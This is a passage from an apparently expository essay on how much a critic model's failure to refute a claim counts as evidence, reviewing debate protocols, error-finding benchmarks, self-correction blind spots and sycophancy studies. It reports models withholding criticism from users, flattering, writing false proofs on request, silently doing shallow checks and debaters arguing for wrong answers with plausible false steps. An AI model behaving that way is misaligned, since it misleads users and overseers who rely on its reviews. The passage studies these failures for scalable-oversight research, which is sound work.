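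They also give a method for constructing such arguments. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, the debater ends up with enough plausible false assumptions to support it. The debater doesn't need to know which assumptions are false, so a model could follow this method without intending to deceive anyone.

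A critic that finds no flaw in an argument may still have good evidence against its conclusion, as the honest debater does in the RSA example. Asking a model to "find the mistake in this proof" is therefore different from asking it to "argue that this result is false", and failure at the first task is only weak evidence that the model would fail at the second.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can rely on debaters to expose flaws only if random checking would probably find them too, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding the false step. Assuming a sound argument always passes, finding no flaw gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01 in favor of soundness. If the conclusion could fail only when at least 5% of the steps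 were wrong, 100 random checks would miss every flaw less than 1% of the time, and the ratio would be about 170.

Zhang and colleagues count a check as evidence only if it has a chance of exposing an error. In their example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a model's schedule contains a clash. If there are J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says to defend it. If the model could choose which requirement to show, there would be no such minimum. There is also no known minimum chance that asking a chatbot whether it sees any problems will expose an error.

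### Debates designed for hidden flaws

One response is to require the whole argument in writing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the first debater writes out every step and the second points to a step it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step. Because every step is written down, the second debater can check each one, with about as much work as it took to produce them.

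The proofs mainly assume that a person with enough time could have checked the whole written argument, and that the debaters can predict how people would judge any step. If people's judgments vary, the result must also not be too sensitive to small changes in them. If the chance of a "yes" shifts by at most one percentage point on every question put to people, the chance of the final outcome must shift by less than K points, where K is a constant.

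Under these assumptions the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates raises this to about 98%. The number of human judgments grows with the square of K but not with the length of the argument. If every step of the argument matters, however, K can grow with the length, and then debate no longer reduces the number of judgments needed.

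In one of the paper's examples, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates a three-quarters chance that a person would find a clear flaw in that study's method. The opponent challenges this estimate. Human raters then look at that study alone, and the first model wins if close to three quarters of them see the flaw.

People give these judgments only during training. In use, the system accepts the first model's answer if the second model points out no flaw. This is reasonable if the assumptions hold and training has taught the second model to find and report flaws.

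Writing everything out takes a lot of work, and much expert knowledge has no complete written justification. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking a claim into parts but changes the opponent's task. The *prover*, Alice, divides the claim into subclaims. The *estimator*, Bob, gives each one a probability and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and then divides that subclaim. At the last level, a human judges the subclaim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob was and whether she named the right direction.

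Suppose that exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. If all ten are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 every time. The scoring therefore rewards Alice when she can support her claim, but not when she is relying on nobody finding the flaw.

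The guarantee for an honest Alice requires that she can answer every subquestion correctly and that her argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of changing, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ = 4. A proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps has ρ = 1,000, because one error in an unknown place gives each step only a 0.1% chance of being wrong but still invalidates the proof.

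If both conditions hold and the debate has d levels, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> against any Bob. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice needs neither condition. For any strategy she uses, some Bob keeps her average payoff to at most 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not enormously more if each claim has few subclaims. Each extra subclaim multiplies the bound on his size by about eight.

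In this system, an argument doesn't automatically win when nobody can find a flaw in it, because Bob can still answer it with well-placed doubt. The protocol may therefore reject a true claim if Alice's only argument for it is unstable, even though both players know she is right.

The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure the right verdict on any particular one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove only that a suitable Bob exists. Their method for constructing him requires knowing the true answers, so finding out whether ordinary training can produce him will take experiments. Three of the researchers found and fixed an incorrect definition of stability in an earlier version of the theorem.

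In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether debate can realistically assume two equally able models, one of them truthful. They show that a single untrusted model can prove the result of a long computation to a much weaker checker if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgments or database look-ups behind it are wrong. The checker can then test a sample of those judgments or look-ups. But the paper also cites a proof that no such shortcut works for all computations. If the result depends on every look-up being right, the checker may have to verify them all.

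Many mathematical proofs are fragile in this way. As another remedy, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debates could require a machine-checked proof for each mathematical subclaim and leave only the less precise subclaims to the estimator.

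## How often AI critics miss errors, including their own

Even when a false claim has a refutation, the critic has to find it. To estimate how often models do, researchers give them claims already known to be false and count how many they refute. Most of these tests use computer programs and mathematical proofs, because people can check afterwards whether an objection was right. The tests measure finding and stating together (d × v in the likelihood-ratio formula), since researchers see only the objections that the model writes down. But the model has no user to please in these tests, so most misses are probably failures to find the refutation rather than to state it.

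### Breaking programs that don't work

The claim "this program solves the problem" is false if the program gives a wrong answer for even one permitted input, and that input is a witness. For example, a program might search for the largest number in a list by starting with zero as its best guess. It works unless every number is negative, so the list −3, −5 is a witness. Errors in programming contests usually take more work to expose.

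In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models contest problems with incorrect programs and asked for inputs on which the programs fail. Judging by its contest rating, OpenAI's o3-mini, a *reasoning model* (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), could solve about 48% of the problems from scratch. But it found failing inputs for fewer than 9% of the incorrect programs, even when it could run code, and seeing a correct solution barely helped.

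Checking an answer was harder here than producing one, contrary to what people often assume. A solver can use any method that works, but a critic has to understand someone else's method and find the unusual input that defeats it, which a correct solution doesn't reveal. If a critic breaks 9% of wrong programs and never raises a false objection, its failure to break a program has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in favor of the program being correct, which raises a 50% prior to 52%.

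Newer models do better. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an agent to attack programs that had passed a weak set of tests but failed the official one. To succeed, the agent had to find an input that obeyed the problem's rules and that a verified solution handled but the target program failed on. It broke 64.8% of the programs using DeepSeek V3.2, 51.4% using GPT-5-mini and 35.7% using Gemini 3.0 Flash. These figures aren't directly comparable with o3-mini's, because the programs were different and the agent had more help, including a module for generating extreme inputs and several attempts at each program.

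In Shi and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 broke only 23.8% of the programs with reasoning switched off. The agent's tools seem to have mattered less than reasoning. When the agent couldn't revise failed attempts, GPT-5-mini's rate fell from 51.4% to 46.6%, and removing any other component lowered it by less than two points. Even the best model missed about 35% of programs that were certainly wrong, so the likelihood ratio of its failures is at most about 2.8.

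Models may be weak at finding counterexamples partly because they have had little practice. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) notes that training data on counterexamples is scarce and that a model learning to find them rarely gets a reward. To address this, it alters existing mathematical statements to create many training problems. Models trained on these problems did substantially better than existing ones on three new benchmarks.

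A critic can also miss errors because it doesn't search hard enough. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on randomly sampled open conjectures in mathematics. A model that rated the novelty of the counterexamples classed about 60% of those from the first two passes as "off-the-shelf" and the rest as standard constructions. Five of the six from the third pass required a nontrivial modification of known work. After two passes, then, the models had still failed to refute some conjectures that were false as stated. Some of the counterexamples relied only on a mistake in the wording, such as a missing hypothesis, and did not refute the intended conjecture.

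### Finding flaws in proofs

A proof written in English can't be run like a program to test it, so someone has to read it. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on Olympiad-level proofs that other models had written and human experts had graded. It reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. Average scores ranged from 76.6% for the small open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

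If the models made both kinds of mistake equally often, those scores would mean that the weakest model was 3.3 times as likely to accept a correct proof as a flawed one, and the strongest 7.1 times. But the small models' mistakes were mostly accepting flawed proofs. On average, they did this 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Approval from a small model is therefore weaker evidence than its overall accuracy suggests.

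Naik and colleagues found two common ways models miss an error. Sometimes the model repeats the flawed step in its own reasoning and approves it. In other cases, it detects that the proof lacks an argument, makes one up, and approves the proof as if the author had supplied it. In one prompt, the researchers use the second tendency by asking the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

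The choice of prompt had a large effect even on the strongest models. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking brought the rate of missed errors close to zero for most models, so passing such a check is strong evidence that a proof is correct. But the prompt also made them reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%.

A critic can always catch more errors by rejecting more proofs, so its catch rate means little without its false alarm rate. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore limit false alarms and count how many incorrect solutions a verifier catches. They deliberately use fairly weak models to simulate problems too hard for the critic.

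Their system, OSVerify, splits a solution into parts and has the model propose possible errors in each. The model then checks every proposed error in separate calls, and the system rejects the solution if enough calls confirm the same error. The table shows the results for the open model gpt-oss-120b when the system was allowed to reject at most 5% of correct solutions.

| Source of the problems | Incorrect solutions caught by 16 votes on the whole solution | Caught by OSVerify | Caught by OSVerify with a specially trained checker |
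|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, a university competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify, proofs marked step by step by experts | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof, research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On the research problems, passing the vote multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by about 1.5, and passing the best version of OSVerify multiplies them by about 2.5. All these catch rates are somewhat inflated, because Nie and colleagues chose each method's rejection threshold on the same problems they used to measure its performance. A stronger model would presumably catch more errors.

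Adding votes soon stopped helping, because more votes can't reveal an error that the model never detects. Giving the model a specific possible error to check helped more. On the First Proof problems, the area under the ROC curve was 0.68 when the model judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific proposed errors. Asking a chatbot "is anything wrong with this?" gives it the harder task of judging the work as a whole.

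### Seven hundred Erdős problems

In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent's verifier checked its proofs in ordinary language, and that 212 answers came through as potentially correct. Mathematicians found 12 of them too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

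The verifier may have worked fairly well, even though the mathematicians found that just under 32% of the answers it passed were correct. Suppose that the 488 answers it stopped were all wrong. Then, leaving out the ambiguous cases, the agent produced 63 correct answers and 625 wrong ones, and the verifier stopped 78% of the wrong ones. Passing the verifier therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 4.6 (the likelihood ratio). But only about 9% of the answers were correct to begin with, so the share among passing answers was still just under 32%. If half of the answers had been correct, 82% of those that passed the same verifier would have been correct.

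This estimate is generous to the verifier. Feng and colleagues graded only the answers it accepted, so we don't know how many correct ones it rejected. If it rejected as many correct answers as it accepted, the likelihood ratio was only about 2. The grades may also contain errors, because most of the mathematicians who did the first round weren't specialists in the relevant areas, and they worked quickly to narrow the answers to 27 candidates for the experts.

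Nie and colleagues give a formula for the amount of reading that such a pile creates. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, c the share of incorrect ones that the verifier catches, and f the share of correct ones that it wrongly rejects. For each correct solution that gets through, an expert must read on average

**1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / (p(1 − f))**

solutions in total. With c = 58% and f = 5%, as in OSVerify's result on the research problems, that comes to about 1.4 when half of the candidates are correct, 5 when a tenth are, and 45 when one in a hundred is. In the Erdős study, the mathematicians graded about 3 answers for each one that was technically correct and about 15 for each one that answered the intended question.

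The 50 answers that were correct but missed the point show a different weakness. Most came from a flawed or misread problem statement, and the misreading often made the problem trivial. A verifier that interprets the question the same way as the solver will find no error in such a proof, because the proof is correct for the problem as they both read it.

### What a machine-checked proof replaces

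In October 2026 OpenAI released results on a much larger scale. According to Liu, an internal model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts, about half of which were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this counts only errors that someone had found and considered serious enough for withdrawal. When Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 of OpenAI's preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area, it found nontrivial mistakes in all 11. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. The main conclusions still held after the papers were revised. The failure of OpenAI's models to find an error was therefore poor evidence that a paper had none, though it would not have misled anyone about the main results of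 these 11.

Machine checking provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's skill at finding errors. When someone writes a proof in Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts the proof only if all of them follow, so the reader doesn't have to infer anything from a critic's silence. This works even for proofs too long for a human critic to check. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean formalization, reportedly of about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note.

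Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Liu describes a dispute over an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The result's Lean certificate runs to about 230,000 lines, but critics questioned whether the formal statement faithfully captures the informal one. Feng and colleagues warn that formal verification also can't detect a misread question or reveal that a solution is already in the literature. Formal checking therefore reduces the critic's job to comparing a statement and its definitions with the intended claim. An experienced mathematician's failure to find a mismatch there is probably much stronger evidence than a failure to find a flaw in hundreds of pages of argument.

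### A critic that has seen the earlier drafts

Most reasoning still comes without a formal proof, and in those cases what the critic has already read matters. ProofCouncil is a mathematics agent in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticises each draft. The critic normally retains the earlier drafts and its own comments on them, but the system clears its memory every three rounds. If a critic with memory of earlier rounds accepts a proof, a fresh critic must also accept it before the system returns the proof as a solution.

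*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent entered in the second round of First Proof, where referees judged its solutions to 6 of the 10 problems correct up to minor revisions. On the tenth problem, the critic with a memory accepted the draft in seven rounds, but fresh critics rejected it each time. The referees agreed with the fresh critics that the proof was incomplete. Without the fresh critics, the system would have submitted the proof as complete.

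A critic that has asked for changes may start judging whether the author made them instead of whether the proof works. Schmitt and colleagues don't test this explanation, and seven acceptances on a single problem amount to one observation. The final system also wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected proofs on other problems. On the eighth, a critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected because it relied on a technical assertion that its references didn't support. On the third, the critic rejected every draft, although the referees found the last one correct apart from minor revisions.

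Schmitt and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 Pro the failed proof for the eighth problem again. The model partly identified the weak point but underestimated how serious it was, recommending only minor revisions. After it saw a human solution, it called for major revisions, and after reading the referees' reports, it agreed that the central assertion was unproved. A user who read only the initial verdict of "minor revisions" would count the review as a failed rebuttal, but one who read the comments would know where to look for the gap.

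### Models as critics of their own answers

ProofCouncil's critic and author were separate copies of one model. Often a single copy does both jobs in the same conversation, and research had raised doubts about this before reasoning models became common. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that models' critiques lagged behind their judgements. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that models failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) cites the 2023 result as a reason to use several models as critics.

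A model may miss its own error because it doesn't know enough to recognise it, or because it fails to apply what it knows to its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) is designed to distinguish these explanations. It places the same error, identically worded, in either the user's message or the model's own reply, which the model then continues. If the model corrects the error only in the user's message, lack of knowledge can't be why it missed the error in its own reply.

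The *blind spot* is the proportion by which a model's accuracy falls when an error appears to be its own instead of the user's. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the mistake and 40% of the time when the same mistake appears to be its own, the blind spot is 50%. Tsui measured it on trivial questions with a wrong answer inserted, on school mathematics problems with a faulty step inserted, and on harder problems with mistakes that models had made themselves. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Among commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

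Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Evidently the models could correct many of these mistakes but didn't until one of these words was added.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Ordinary training conversations are mostly polished answers, and the typical one contains no words like "Wait" that introduce a correction. In two of the datasets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contains between 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the average of 64.5% does not describe recent ones. A few reasoning models did slightly better on errors presented as their own.

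Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each one back to the model as if it came from the user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so even for the older models, the 64.5% is not the share of real mistakes that a user could catch by pasting an answer into a new message. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest, or they may have failed to use what they knew. If they mostly lacked the knowledge, moving an answer to a new conversation removes one obstacle but leaves a larger one.

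Models also tend to be more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked six open models how confident they were in each possible answer to multiple-choice questions, including the wrong answers. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message, depending on how the experimenters asked about confidence. When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, the difference was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model but 35 for the larger Qwen model.

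Expected calibration error was also higher for the "own" answers, by 10 to 26 percentage points on average. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating, which needs no retraining. This might work less well if the user seems attached to the answer, since sycophancy would push the model's confidence back up. The experiment measured confidence, not the ability to find errors, so it supports only a modest conclusion. If a model says it has reviewed its answer and is still 95% sure, some of that confidence may come from the answer's position in the conversation.

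### Errors that several critics miss

Adding more critics can make up for one critic's blind spots only if they miss different errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) suggests that they may not. When models wrote 50 test cases for each of a large set of programming problems, the tests often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs that people had submitted. Programs written by models did substantially better on model-written tests than on the official ones, probably because a model that overlooks an unusual case when writing a program also overlooks it when writing the tests. A program may therefore pass such tests only because they omit the cases it gets wrong.

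A similar problem arises when the critic and the author misread a question in the same way. ProofCouncil's developers also tried it on open problems from working mathematicians, and 2 of the 21 outputs that received expert feedback solved an easier problem than the one intended. Schmitt and colleagues think the critic is unlikely to catch such cases because it interprets the problem as the author does.

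A recent proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for over 50 years, went through human review and 12 rounds of AI review using models from Anthropic and OpenAI before OSVerify found a mistake that all of them had missed. If each AI round had a 30% chance of finding the mistake, independent of the others, all 12 would have failed only about 1.4% of the time. So either the chance was very low in every round, or the rounds tended to fail together. Nie and colleagues presumably chose this case because it was striking, so we can't infer from it how common such failures are. OSVerify's way of searching made up for its older model, since, according to Liu, it was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, while the failed reviews had included the newer GPT-6 Astra.

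Different models sometimes disagree in useful ways. Xu and colleagues built a system to attack an open problem in coding theory and had three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, review each claimed solution. In three of the 12 reviews, Google's model approved a proof that OpenAI's rejected, once calling it "mathematically rigorous". With Google's model as its only critic, the system would have reported three solutions to a problem that is still open. However, no expert examined the three proofs, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a second review by the same model might have helped just as much.

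Ten of the 36 verdicts in their logs weren't judgements, because Anthropic's model had returned an error or a reply the software couldn't read. The system recorded all ten as rejections, and since approval had to be unanimous, no proof could have passed in 10 of the 12 reviews. A system that recorded these failures as "no objection" would make the opposite mistake and treat a technical failure as a failed rebuttal.

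Varying the question may be as useful as varying the model. Naik and colleagues searched for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120b identify the errors in 140 flawed proofs. With the strictest single prompt, the model found the correct error in 108 of them. With 12 prompts that each told it to check the proof in a different way, it found all but 3 together. The model could therefore find nearly all of these errors, but which ones it missed depended on the prompt. However, the researchers had tuned the prompts on these same proofs, and the prompts also led the model to reject up to 37% of correct proofs. To limit these false alarms, they built a second set of 12 checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least 8. On ProofBench, one of their three sets of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

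## When models hold back objections or invent them

The critic in the previous section's tests had no user to please, so those tests provide little evidence about premise 3, that a critic states the refutation it has found. The café owner, however, has told the model how much she is looking forward to the second branch, and it may leave out an objection that it would have raised about a stranger's plan. This lowers v, the factor for premise 3 in the likelihood-ratio formula.

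### How training on approval rewards agreement

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model will tend to score those answers higher.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

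Training can amplify a modest preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of training that multiplies each answer's probability by e<sup>βr</sup>, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The paper proves that agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when e<sup>βr</sup> is larger, on average, for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user.

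Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief half the time before training, and that agreeing answers earn a reward of 1.2 and correcting ones 1.0. If β is 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e<sup>5 × 0.2</sup>, or about 2.7, and agreement rises from 50% to 73%. A model that knew better and agreed only 1% of the time before training would still agree less than 3% of the time afterwards. Training therefore increases agreement most where the model was unsure to begin with. In the experiments of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, rewards often favoured agreement, and this changed behaviour in every configuration they tried.

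### Milder criticism of the user's own work

Sharma and colleagues also asked five chatbots to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, then repeated the request with an added sentence such as "I wrote the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The comments on the same text were more positive when the user said they had written it or liked it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it.

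Those chatbots are outdated, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, first commented on "the narrator" of each post and then received the same post as a message from the user. After judging the narrator to be in the wrong, Claude withheld that judgement from the user in 27.7% of cases, GPT-5 in 40.6% and Llama in 46.3%. The models rarely did the opposite. Claude never criticised a user after clearing the narrator, and Llama did so in 4% of such cases.

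If we treat these figures as estimates of v, they put it between 0.54 and 0.72. With the fairly good critic from the earlier example, the likelihood ratio of a failed rebuttal would fall from 1.8 to about 1.7 for Claude and 1.4 for Llama. But moral judgements aren't refutations, and the two versions differed in more than authorship. The first asked for an evaluation, while the second contained only the post, so a model may have withheld some criticism because nobody had asked for it. A model will probably raise more objections when someone explicitly asks for them.

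Telling a model that the user had been feeling lonely also raised the rate of withheld judgements, by an average of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for joy. On a second set of posts, which expressed unpopular opinions, the models rarely moved from disagreement to full agreement. More often, they found some merit in the opinion or took no position. When Li and colleagues described the user as angry, GPT-4o's rate of moving from disagreement to no position rose by 63.2 points. A non-committal reply contains no flattery to make the user suspicious, and the user can easily mistake it for a failed attempt at rebuttal.

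### Pleasing the user or believing the prompt

A model may agree with a user because the user's message changed its answer, not because it is holding back an objection. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 families on multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly. The researchers added a claim supporting a wrong answer and varied its source. The models followed the claim much more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user.

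The researchers also told the models that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. If the models had been hiding their real answer to please the user, the effect should have shrunk when only the grader would see the answer. On factual questions, some apparent silence is therefore a failure of premise 2, because the critic no longer finds the refutation once it has read the claim. This is close to what Wang and Stengel-Eskin call suggestibility. Suggestibility doesn't explain the Reddit result as easily, since both versions of each post contained the same information about the conflict.

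A model that sticks to its objections isn't necessarily a better critic, because it may simply be less responsive to everything in the prompt, including a good answer to those objections. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a more credible source, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, and Opus was also slower to accept justified corrections. Instructions not to defer to the user reduced both kinds of updating.

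### Requests to prove something false

A user can take a claim for granted in a request without expressing any attachment to it. Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*, asked models about health claims that fact-checkers had found false, such as the claim that vegetarians are unaffected by COVID. When the question was neutral, ChatGPT supported 26% of the claims. When asked for an article citing evidence for the "fact", it supported 62%. For Bing Copilot, which drew on web pages, the share rose only from 23% to 28%.

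Someone who asks for an article may want persuasive writing, so part of that increase could be obedience. A request for a proof is a cleaner test, because a false statement has no proof. BrokenArXiv, a benchmark on the MathArena platform, consists of such requests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) explains that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview extracts a result from the abstract of a recent mathematics paper and writes a plausible statement that contradicts it, for example by reversing an implication. Automatic checks and human reviewers then remove unsuitable cases. The remaining 87 statements are false if the papers are right.

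The prompt only tells the model to try to prove the statement. A model gets full marks for recognising that the statement is false or admitting that it has no proof. It gets half marks for changing the statement without saying so, and none for claiming to prove the original or a version that still contradicts the paper.

GPT-5.5 scored 71.7%, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 16.2%, DeepSeek-v4-Pro 14.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. Because attempts could earn half marks, these scores can't be converted directly into a rate of false proofs, but Claude must have scored zero on at least 91% of its attempts and GPT-5.5 on at most 28%. GPT-5.5 nearly doubled its predecessor's score, so figures from spring 2026 may not describe later models.

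Lack of mathematical ability doesn't explain all of this. On a related test of research questions, Gemini and GPT-5.4 did about equally well (66.4% and 67.0%), yet GPT-5.4 scored more than twice as high on BrokenArXiv. A model can also get full marks just by admitting that it can't prove the statement, without refuting it.

The benchmark's developers tried two changes on the 56 statements from March 2026. In one, a critic reviewed each proof and the model could revise it up to twice. In the other, the prompt allowed the model to disprove the statement and required a verdict of true or false. They also asked for verdicts on the 56 original, true statements.

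| Model | Score when asked to prove the false statement | Score with a critic and revisions | False statements called false | True statements called false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13.8% | 34.8% | 60.7% | 18.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 12.1% | 12.5% | 49.1% | 36.6% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 7.1% | 27.8% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

The last column assumes that every wrong answer about a true statement was a verdict of "false". Gemini called 60.7% of the false statements false when the prompt allowed that answer, but when the prompt asked for a proof, at most 28% of its answers can have earned any marks. Although some of its correct verdicts were presumably guesses, the request for a proof seems to have kept Gemini from rejecting many statements that it was able to reject.

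Allowing a disproof didn't make the models reliable judges. Gemini was about 2.1 times as likely to call a true statement true as to call a false one true, so its verdict of "true" raises a 50% prior to 67%. The ratio was 1.2 for GLM and 0.9 for Step, so Step's approval was, if anything, slight evidence against the statement.

Adding a critic helped less than one might expect, because the models mostly tried to repair their proofs instead of questioning the statement. GLM used all three attempts almost every time, which suggests that its critic kept objecting, yet its score barely changed. GLM treated each objection as a problem with that particular proof and never treated the repeated failures as evidence against the statement.

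*BrokenMath*, an earlier benchmark by Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), helps to distinguish holding back an objection from being unable to find one. It contains 504 competition problems altered to make them false. Models claimed to prove between 29.0% (GPT-5) and 70.2% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of them. For the problems that required proofs, the researchers also checked whether each model could solve the original version. GPT-5 accepted the false version of 47.7% of the problems it couldn't solve and 21.5% of those it could. For Grok 4 the figures were 45.6% and 41.0%. Difficulty clearly matters for GPT-5. But a model may miss the alteration even in a problem it can solve, so 21.5% is an upper limit on how often GPT-5 noticed the error in such a problem and kept quiet.

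Petrov and colleagues then told the models to check that each problem was correct before solving it. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by 34.1 percentage points. But most of the improvement came from answers that proved the correct theorem without mentioning that the user's version was wrong. A user who skimmed such an answer would see a valid proof and could easily conclude that the original claim was true.

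### Refusals and poor work that nobody announces

Training can also make a model unwilling to argue for a particular side. Outright refusals are easy to recognise, and *Who Flips?* set them aside. A fixed position is harder to spot. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) gave models arguments for and against political claims, and the models' answers generally moved in the direction of the arguments. Answers on claims about pornography and child abuse hardly moved, which the paper attributes to safety training. If training stops a critic from objecting to a claim, it does so whether the claim is true or false, so the critic's silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.

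A critic might also put little effort into its search without saying so, and its report of "no problems found" could read just like one from a careful search.

### Objections to true claims

Models also object to true claims, which violates premise 4. The models in the table called between 19% and 47% of true theorems false, even though the prompt presented "true" and "false" as equal options. Telling a model to be strict can lead to more of these false alarms, as it did with Naik and colleagues' proof-checking prompts.

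Users can pressure a model into finding fault with its own correct answers. When Sharma and colleagues replied to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Even if it had admitted every real mistake, an admission would have been only 1.02 times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one.

An invented objection can also be well written. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) had models argue both for and against their prior beliefs. A model judge rated the arguments against those beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. A polished objection is therefore weak evidence that the model that wrote it would reject the claim if asked directly.

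When a model objects to most claims, its silence can be quite informative. Suppose it objects to 95% of false claims and 80% of true ones. Its objections are weak evidence that a claim is false, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. But it stays silent on 20% of true claims and only 5% of false ones, so its silence favours truth by a ratio of 4. Silence is rare, however, occurring for one claim in eight if half are true. Users will mostly receive objections and have to judge these themselves, and those who dismiss all of them are left with only their own opinion.

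### Small changes of wording

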